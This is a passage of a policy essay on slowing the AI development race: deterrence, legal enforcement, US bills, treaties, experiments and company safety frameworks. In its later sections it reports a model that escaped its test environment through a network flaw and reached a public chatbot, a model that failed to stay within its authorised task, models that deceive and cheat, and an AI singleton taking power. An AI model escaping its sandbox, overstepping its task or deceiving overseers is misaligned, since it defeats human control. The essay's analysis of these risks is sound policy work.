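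The threat is also weaker coming from China. Both countries would keep some chips in storage, out of each other's reach, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. Davidson calculates that mutual destruction in 2040 would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth. China would therefore fall further behind if it punished an American breach.

Kokotajlo accepts that a country might call its rivals' bluff. He says this would happen only if the rivals thought the project would probably turn out fine, and that the world would still have gained several years of slower progress. But on the numbers above, "probably fine" could include a 25% chance of disaster. Deterrence stops only the projects that rivals fear more than losing their own data centres, so very dangerous projects could still go ahead. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even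 if countries adopt the plan, and the group gives something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the strikes automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy without anyone having decided to strike. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks exposed data centres are dangerous even when people are in charge, because a country that expects to lose them may feel it has to use them first.

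Davidson also suggests that countries stop building chips and data centres, and let software improve slowly. If the deal then failed, the rivals would need time to build more hardware, so neither could leap ahead as quickly. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but prefers to restrict software, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra computing power could also allow safer methods, such as an alignment technique that needed ten times as much. Davidson replies that countries could easily limit hardware first and relax the limits later, but that it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy data centres they had already built. That seems a good reason to start with hardware, although better software is more likely to leak to secret projects.

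The two countries might not both find the same deal attractive. Astral Codex Ten notes that an enforced tie would favour China, which is behind. Davidson fears that Plan A would also leave China better placed to win if the deal later collapsed. An American government that shared this fear might prefer to keep its lead, even if it agreed that racing was dangerous.

### Keeping level is not the same as staying safe

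MAIM is mostly a response to one country getting too far ahead. A defender of the proposal, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, wrote that the threat to a state's security comes from the gap between countries' AI capabilities, not from how capable any one country's AI is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced AI exceeds the safety threshold, regardless of the gap between rivals.

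Two countries could therefore stay exactly level while both became more dangerous. In the earlier example where AI advanced four times as fast as safety, the chance of disaster would be about 6% within two years and about 21% within four, even if neither country ever gained a lead that would justify sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja say states also have reason to intervene because a rival might lose control of its AI during full recursive self-improvement. Threatening to intervene on these grounds could prevent this especially dangerous way of developing AI. But companies could still pass the safety threshold more slowly, with people involved in the research. A state that feared losing control would also have to restrain its own companies, and sabotaging foreign ones doesn't do that.

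Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such deterrence to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. They also warn that deterrence could make AI less safe while it lasts. To stay competitive, each state would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power.

Plan A limits capability more directly, but the limit depends on officials recognising danger. Kokotajlo's main worry is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous. He gives the example of a company that finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which makes it much more capable but also breaks existing alignment techniques. If the company's government thought this was safe, and other governments were worried but not enough to destroy the data centres, those other governments could use only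 tariffs and diplomatic pressure.

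## Who could enforce a limit

Rivals can punish a breach by racing or by sabotage, but both add to the danger. A government can avoid this by fining a company on its own territory or ordering it to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, racing was worth 1 more than restraint whatever the rival did. The table shows the same game after a government subtracts 2 from the payoff of every company that races.

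| Penalty of 2 for racing | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Restraint is now the better choice whatever the other company does. It yields 3 rather than 2 if the other holds back, and 0 rather than −1 if the other races. The penalty in the opening section fell only on a company that raced alone, so it produced a stag hunt, in which each company still had to trust the other to hold back. Penalizing every company that races removes the need for trust, at least between companies under the same government.

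A government won't catch every company that exceeds the limit, so the penalty has to be larger than the gain from exceeding it. If the government catches one in four, the penalty must be more than four times the gain. If it also mistakenly punishes 15% of the companies that kept to the limit, complying lowers a company's chance of punishment by only ten percentage points, and the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. A fine that large may be impossible to collect. An order to halt the project can still work, because a company gains little from racing if it can't complete the project.

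The government also needs a reason to restrain its companies, and whether it has one depends partly on what it expects other governments to do. Suppose letting its companies race gives it a lead over other countries worth 5 units, and a disaster would do it 100 units of harm. It gains from enforcing a limit only if the limit lowers the chance of disaster by more than five percentage points. If foreign companies will race anyway, so that a national limit removes only half of the risk from racing, then racing must add more than ten points of risk for the limit to be worthwhile. But if other countries adopt the same limit, the government gives up no lead, and even a small reduction in risk is worth having.

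### Why companies can't simply sign a contract

Companies could try to create the penalty themselves by signing a contract to slow down that requires them to pay damages if they break it. Competition law makes this risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts won't enforce a contract that violates it.

A safety motive may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Regulators also expect companies to compete on technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million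 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

AI companies that slowed down for safety would have a more sympathetic case than carmakers that kept exhaust dirtier, and courts often let rivals set safety standards together. But a joint limit on how capable their products may become is harder to defend than a safety standard. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint was worth only 1 more than racing alone, so a company would stay out of the agreement if its expected loss from lawsuits were more than 1.

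Companies can largely avoid antitrust risk by asking a government to impose the limit, because US law protects joint lobbying. The request in *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore much safer legally than a pact between the signers' employers. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The president has less power to help, because even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, state attorneys general and customers could still sue, and customers can claim three times their losses.

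### What the White House has done

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework in which developers let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that 30 was a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It binds federal agencies, but companies take part voluntarily.

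Later that month, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Congress had passed no AI law that allowed this. Rep. Ted Lieu explains in Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) that the Commerce Department resorted, awkwardly, to an export law because of the models' hacking abilities.

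So the US government can already stop a leading company quickly. But an export law mainly controls who may receive a model, so it is much less useful against a company that keeps a model to itself and uses it to build the next one. A limit on recursive self-improvement would have to cover that activity.

Deterrence would also weaken if companies even suspected the government of punishing them for political reasons. A company that expects such punishment has less to gain from staying within a limit, like the companies in the earlier example that risked punishment by mistake. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warns that the June order's provisions on early access could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain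 risk, and Anthropic sued to overturn the designation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, commits them to less. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of its single page. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge. The companies also promise to meet regularly to develop standards, and accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

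President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. A company that falsely claimed to follow it might face a consumer-protection case, but for the false claim, not for the speed of its research.

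The companies set deadlines later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to see which companies are keeping their promises, but a company could keep every promise and still develop AI as fast as it can.

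### Three bills and a speed limit

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ a good deal in what else the government could compel.

| Bill | Who examines the models | Main power | Effect on pace |
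|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | No general limit |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, without which a company can't release an advanced model | Can delay releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models that fail them | Can limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development |

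Only the SAFE AI Act addresses pace directly. Under the act, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. Violations would bring civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

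The bill's main weakness is its schedule. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, but most other provisions would start only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those provisions wouldn't apply until July 2028. If development has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months now brings as much progress as three years used to.

Emergency powers can't fully replace a pace limit in the meantime. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic circulated a narrower bill in October. CNA reports that it would let a judge halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing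 more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A race above the safety threshold may never include a step that meets such a test, because each new model adds only a little to the danger.

Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than that bill. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the government could block models it found unsafe, and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing.

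The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a company takes four months to develop each model and can't make progress on the next until the new one is allowed to help, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about seven months. If AI later cuts the four months to one, the cycle still takes about four, so the wait slows development proportionally more when development would otherwise be faster.

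The wait limits how many generations a company can produce in a year, to about four with a 90-day wait and six with a 60-day one, but not how much more capable each generation is. If every generation doubled capability, a 60-day wait would still allow a 64-fold increase in a year. The company's older models can also keep working on the successor during the wait, which makes the real delay shorter than in the example. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating. Amodei's fifth part, the safety thresholds, is supposed to deal with this, and it is the part that requires a reliable test of danger.

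### Whether the government would act

Congress legislates slowly. Rep. Jay Obernolte explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that he and a colleague split one AI package into 11 bills because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees. By mid-September, none of the bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

The November elections improved the chances of a law limiting AI development, as Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the new majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. An AI accident could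 produce those votes quickly. Otherwise, supporters would probably have to persuade Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

States could act first, since none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois already have binding frontier AI safety laws, but California's and New York's mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

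A regulator that does act may end up serving the companies it regulates, for example through rules that keep competitors out. This problem is called regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to Amodei's plan partly because large companies can afford large legal teams. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* similarly argues that the mandatory testing OpenAI supports would favour big, well-funded developers. Reduced competition is a real economic loss, but it needn't make AI more dangerous. In the budget model described earlier, Dziuda and colleagues found that fewer competitors usually meant safer AI.

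The July FRONTIER Act tries to spare small companies from outside safety review. According to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need licensed outside organisations to judge whether their safety plans were adequate. A well-funded company that kept its models private and sold little could therefore spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid review. If the aim is to control the pace of AI development, spending or capability would be a better test than revenue. The newsletter also warns that there may be too few qualified assessors, which would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

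Another form of capture does threaten safety. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, case-by-case regulation could let companies continue dangerously with official approval. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in thezvi, raises the worry that a company could satisfy a rule on risk reports without taking the reports seriously. A numerical limit on growth would leave less to an assessor's judgment, which is one reason to prefer it to a general duty to be safe.

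Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judges Anthropic by its lobbying. The only federal bill it had promoted was the October draft, which contained little of what Amodei's essay recommends. Bullock says he will change his mind if Anthropic puts significant resources into a strong bill. This is a fair test, because a company that expects to win the race does better if it praises regulation while weakening the actual bills.

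Finally, the government may want to win too. At the signing of the accord, Trump predicted that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. A government that believes this would value the lead at far more than the 5 in the earlier example, so it would tolerate much more risk before slowing its own companies.

Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take precautions, although leading American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, that lead would last one to two years. Tighter chip controls could extend it, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat. A national limit could therefore provide useful time for safety research and negotiation, but it would get harder to maintain as the lead shrank.

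### Between states

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's own Plan A begins with an international deal. Domestic rules have a practical advantage because a government with inspectors inside its companies and the power to stop them can keep its promises to other governments.

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. Trump first responded to the September call for a slowdown by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Five days later, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Yet on 20 September, American and Chinese officials discussed a communication channel on AI, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other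 nations in call for control* reports that they pledged further talks on safety. After the two presidents met that week, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a strike on a data centre, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. Neither country has accepted inspections or a penalty.

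Other governments have asked for more. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also calls for work towards an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, though it asks UN members only to "explore" creating one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and doesn't define the thresholds.

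The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call. But countries without a leading AI company can have leverage. The Dutch prime minister signed, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A coalition could make sales of such equipment depend on inspections. The call does not commit anyone to do this, and the Netherlands would have to resist pressure from both the United States and China.

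On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain will pursue the compact while chairing the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most, but it is still a proposal.

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that shows what a binding agreement might contain. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth the size of the large run considered earlier. People could still use existing safe AI. Owners of more than 16 advanced chips (Nvidia H100s or the equivalent) would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor. At the chip speed used earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the training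 limit, so someone with 16 unmonitored chips could do little harm with current methods.

Better methods would change that, so the draft also bans research that would make the limits ineffective. Because such research is hard to detect, the ban would rely on laws, interviews and whistleblowers.

The draft's penalties begin with measures such as trade restrictions. If a state still appeared to be building superintelligence, the parties could disable its project, by force as a last resort. The United States and China, the two leading powers, would have good reason to enforce these terms against others. Suppose a third country's project would cause each of them a loss of 4, and stopping it would cause a loss of 6 that they could split. Neither would act alone, but together each would lose 3 instead of 4.

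No higher authority could enforce a treaty against the two leading powers, the United States and China. If one of them cheated, the other could respond only by leaving the treaty, imposing sanctions or attacking, which are roughly the options it would have without a treaty. The treaty would still help by defining what counts as a breach and by providing for inspectors who could report one early. But between these two powers, it would have to be self-enforcing, like an informal truce.

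### One controlling power

The alternative is an enforcer with no rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the most important matters in its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could enforce a limit on everyone because nobody would be strong enough to refuse.

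A more modest version would put only advanced AI under a single authority. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop it. This would end the race only if the consortium could stop everyone else from building advanced AI in secret, so it would need much the same inspections and penalties as MIRI's treaty.

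Several earlier models suggest that a single project would be safer. In Polborn's example, a developer with no rivals took no risk. A single project would also reduce the danger that the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Independent reviewers could catch some of the project's mistakes, but a project that answered to nobody could ignore the reviewers.

Even without competitors, the leaders of an AI project may take more risk than the public would accept, because they may not care about everyone else's losses. Suppose the leaders would gain 5 from a new system and lose 100 in a disaster. They would accept a risk of up to 5%. If the rest of the world would also gain 5 but lose 1,000, it would accept a risk of only up to 0.5%, a tenth as much.

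They could also use the project to take power. Today a company or government that misuses AI faces others with similar systems. A singleton would be constrained only by its own rules and the people willing to uphold them, and it might last a very long time. If there were a 1% chance each year that its controls failed and someone seized it, the chance over 50 years would be about 40%. People could then be left with a tyrant they had no way of removing, even if AI capability stayed at a safe level.

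States that expected to be excluded from the project would have reason to stop it before it succeeded. A country running the project alone could offer them a share of the benefits, but it would struggle to convince them, because it would later be strong enough to take everything back. Its rivals would see a national project to become a singleton as the same race they already fear.

Members of a joint project could back their promises by spreading the data centres across several countries, dividing the keys needed to run the most capable models, and giving one another's staff access to the work. These measures would have to keep working after the project had built an AI far more capable than any outside it. The country with the most chips on its territory could seize them, and staff could copy the models, so the members would face the same commitment problem inside the project as outside it.

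Giving every member a veto would block many safe steps, but under majority voting the United States or China might refuse to join, since either could be outvoted on a matter it considered vital to its security.

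## How people and companies behave in a race

The models so far predict what people would do if they understood their incentives and acted on them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people actually do. They recruited people online and paired them, and each player ran an imaginary company racing the other's to develop a technology. They played the repeated race described earlier, in which an unsafe step was 1.5 times as long as a safe one and earned more right away. Players could see each other's last move, earnings, risk and progress. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

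Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a setback could wipe out everything a winner had earned. For a winner who had played unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had played unsafe half the time faced half that chance, and a loser faced none. The table applies these rules to players who take the same kind of step every round.

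| Average points for a player | 10% version | 60% version | 90% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Plays unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Plays safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the 10% version, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so they have no reason to agree to play safe. The other two versions are stag hunts, in which each player does best by playing safe if the other does and by being reckless if the other is. A player in the 60% version should play safe only if at least about 68% sure that the other will, while a player in the 90% version needs to be only 3% sure.

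Raising the risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often people played unsafe, although it should have made them far more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered this comparison in advance. Contrary to their expectation, each player's appetite for risk, which they measured separately, didn't predict unsafe play either.

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 players and found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would take an unsafe step. When the two were level and a player had just played safe, the odds that the player's next step would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just taken an unsafe step. Position seemed to matter too. If both had just played safe, the odds were about a third higher for each step the player was behind. This result, which gives the paper its title, is weaker because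 it is barely statistically significant and disappears for players whose own last step was unsafe. Neither analysis was part of the original plan, and because each player's moves influence the other's, the correlations don't prove that one move caused the next.

If people do copy their rivals, two players who both start safe will stay safe, but an unsafe start can keep a race going. Players who took an unsafe first step did tend to take more unsafe steps later. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Starting safe and then copying the rival did best at 90%, but starting unsafe and then copying did best at 60%. The simulation matched the real players' behavior best when payoffs only weakly influenced which strategies spread.

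The experiment can't test the argument that shared danger makes restraint rational, because the danger in the game is private. A rival's unsafe steps can make a player lose the prize but can't cause that player a setback. In an AI catastrophe, each company's recklessness would endanger the others, which might make people more careful or might convince them that their own care was pointless. The players also risked only their earnings from a short online game, and they had no boards, engineers or regulators to consult. The experiment does suggest that people may match a rival's recklessness even when large changes in their own risk barely affect their choices.

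### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' safety policies now also involve some copying of competitors. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, was closer to an unconditional promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic dropped the requirement on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

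The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the fourth premise of the racing argument, that one developer's caution lowers the total risk too little to be worth the position it loses. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For its most capable models, it also makes promises that depend on what its competitors do.

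| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case | Match their level of safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that is no harder to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
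| A close competitor is careless | No specific promise, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

These promises apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that dramatically accelerate AI progress, roughly by doubling its pace. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that the promises already matter. But only the last row of the table describes a close race. The first two rows also require clear or strong evidence about competitors before Anthropic has to hold back, and Anthropic accepts that it often won't have enough information.

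Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

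Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, lets the company consider competitors' weak safeguards in ordinary release decisions. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the extra risk from releasing its own model likely to be low. The framework also doesn't promise a pause in development if a model reaches the critical level for AI research. Google must reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use, but not before developing it further, though it must adequately protect the model's weights. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomes its higher security standard but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

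Conditional promises can work at least as well as unconditional ones. In the repeated games described earlier, a truce held because each side would stop restraining itself if the other did. A company that promised to pause whatever its rivals did would give them no such reason to hold back. But the threat works only if rivals know what would trigger it, and here each company judges for itself whether the others are careful enough. A single careless company could also release all the others from their promises. If each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to keep strong safeguards, there is a 34% chance that at least one won't.

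A company can also rewrite its policy. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions. In 2025 the company withdrew a commitment to design the tests for each new safety level in advance, and then narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Some later changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, for example, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

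People who followed the policy closely disagree about whether dropping the pause broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version by an insider writing in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The writer accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. One commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

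Anthropic may never have been legally or formally bound by its Responsible Scaling Policy, but changing it in February 2026 still makes the company's next promise less credible and gives rivals reason to want more than a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In a follow-up, thezvi calls the new version a plan of action, not a set of commitments.

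### What the companies held back

The first big test of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came on 7 August 2026, when the company concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. A critic had earlier complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

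OpenAI was also dealing with the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and product work continued.

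OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after slowing its development. Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised the release, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). They found it worrying that the model's reasoning had become harder for people to follow, and warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable.

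Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours. Altman and xAI's Elon Musk were among those calling for a slowdown. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind was more guarded, and said the idea was worth considering but needed serious discussion about how to do it. The essay committed Anthropic only to bringing in embedded evaluators. Amodei left limits on the pace of progress to later coordination between companies and governments, and said that pacing didn't mean halting training.

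Within two weeks of the essay, OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. On 20 September, another of its models got out of its test environment. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model, which was supposed to be offline, exploited a network flaw to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff were expected to pause an activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm.

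OpenAI halted training and testing of its most powerful models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It later built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and describing its work to users (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). Two days later, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

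These decisions probably cost the companies revenue, but a company can withhold a product without slowing its research. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to train the withheld model's base further and use it for later GPT-6 models. OpenAI did slow its research when it halted training, but it was responding to its own failures. Even a company racing as fast as it could would stop a run that was breaking out of its test environment. We therefore can't tell from the halts whether OpenAI would hold back a model it considered safe so that its rivals could hold back too.

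Anthropic's decision in November is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had triggered it. Reports differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) says it pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing a model, along with limits on employees' use of it. Delaying training slows the development of frontier models, while delaying a release may slow only what customers get. Both reports may be right, since Amodei's essay describes several measures. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

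Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a close race, and would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic gives up less in its trial of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law, because it waits 14 days instead of 60 to 90. In the earlier example of a company that develops a model every four months, a 90-day wait lengthened the cycle by about 75%, but a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 12%.

### Changed incentives, cheap talk or a protected lead

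The most hopeful explanation of this record is that the companies' incentives have changed. They saw their own systems escape, and the potential harm from a race grew. In the September essay, Amodei argues that slowing down has also become more useful. The pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense to him, because studying that year's models to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater hazard and faster safety research can each make pacing more attractive, so a company could sincerely have opposed a pause in 2023 and support one now.

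The calls could also be cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make freely and that bind nobody, since even a company that intends to race gains if its rivals slow down. Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will too. He also notes that both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong incentive not to slow down.

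An example with invented numbers shows why actions should count for more than statements. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing. If 95% of sincere companies and 80% of bluffers would sign a call for a slowdown, a signature raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to only 54%. If 60% of sincere companies and 30% of bluffers would delay a model by six weeks, a delay raises it from 50% to 67%. Giving up the lead for months, which perhaps 40% of sincere companies and 5% of bluffers would do, raises it from 50% to 89%.

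The market's reaction makes Anthropic's delay a little less convincing. AI stocks fell after the September calls, but Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the company announced its own delay. If investors reward a company for a short delay, a company that was bluffing might choose one too. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and investors may have concluded that the next model was impressive.

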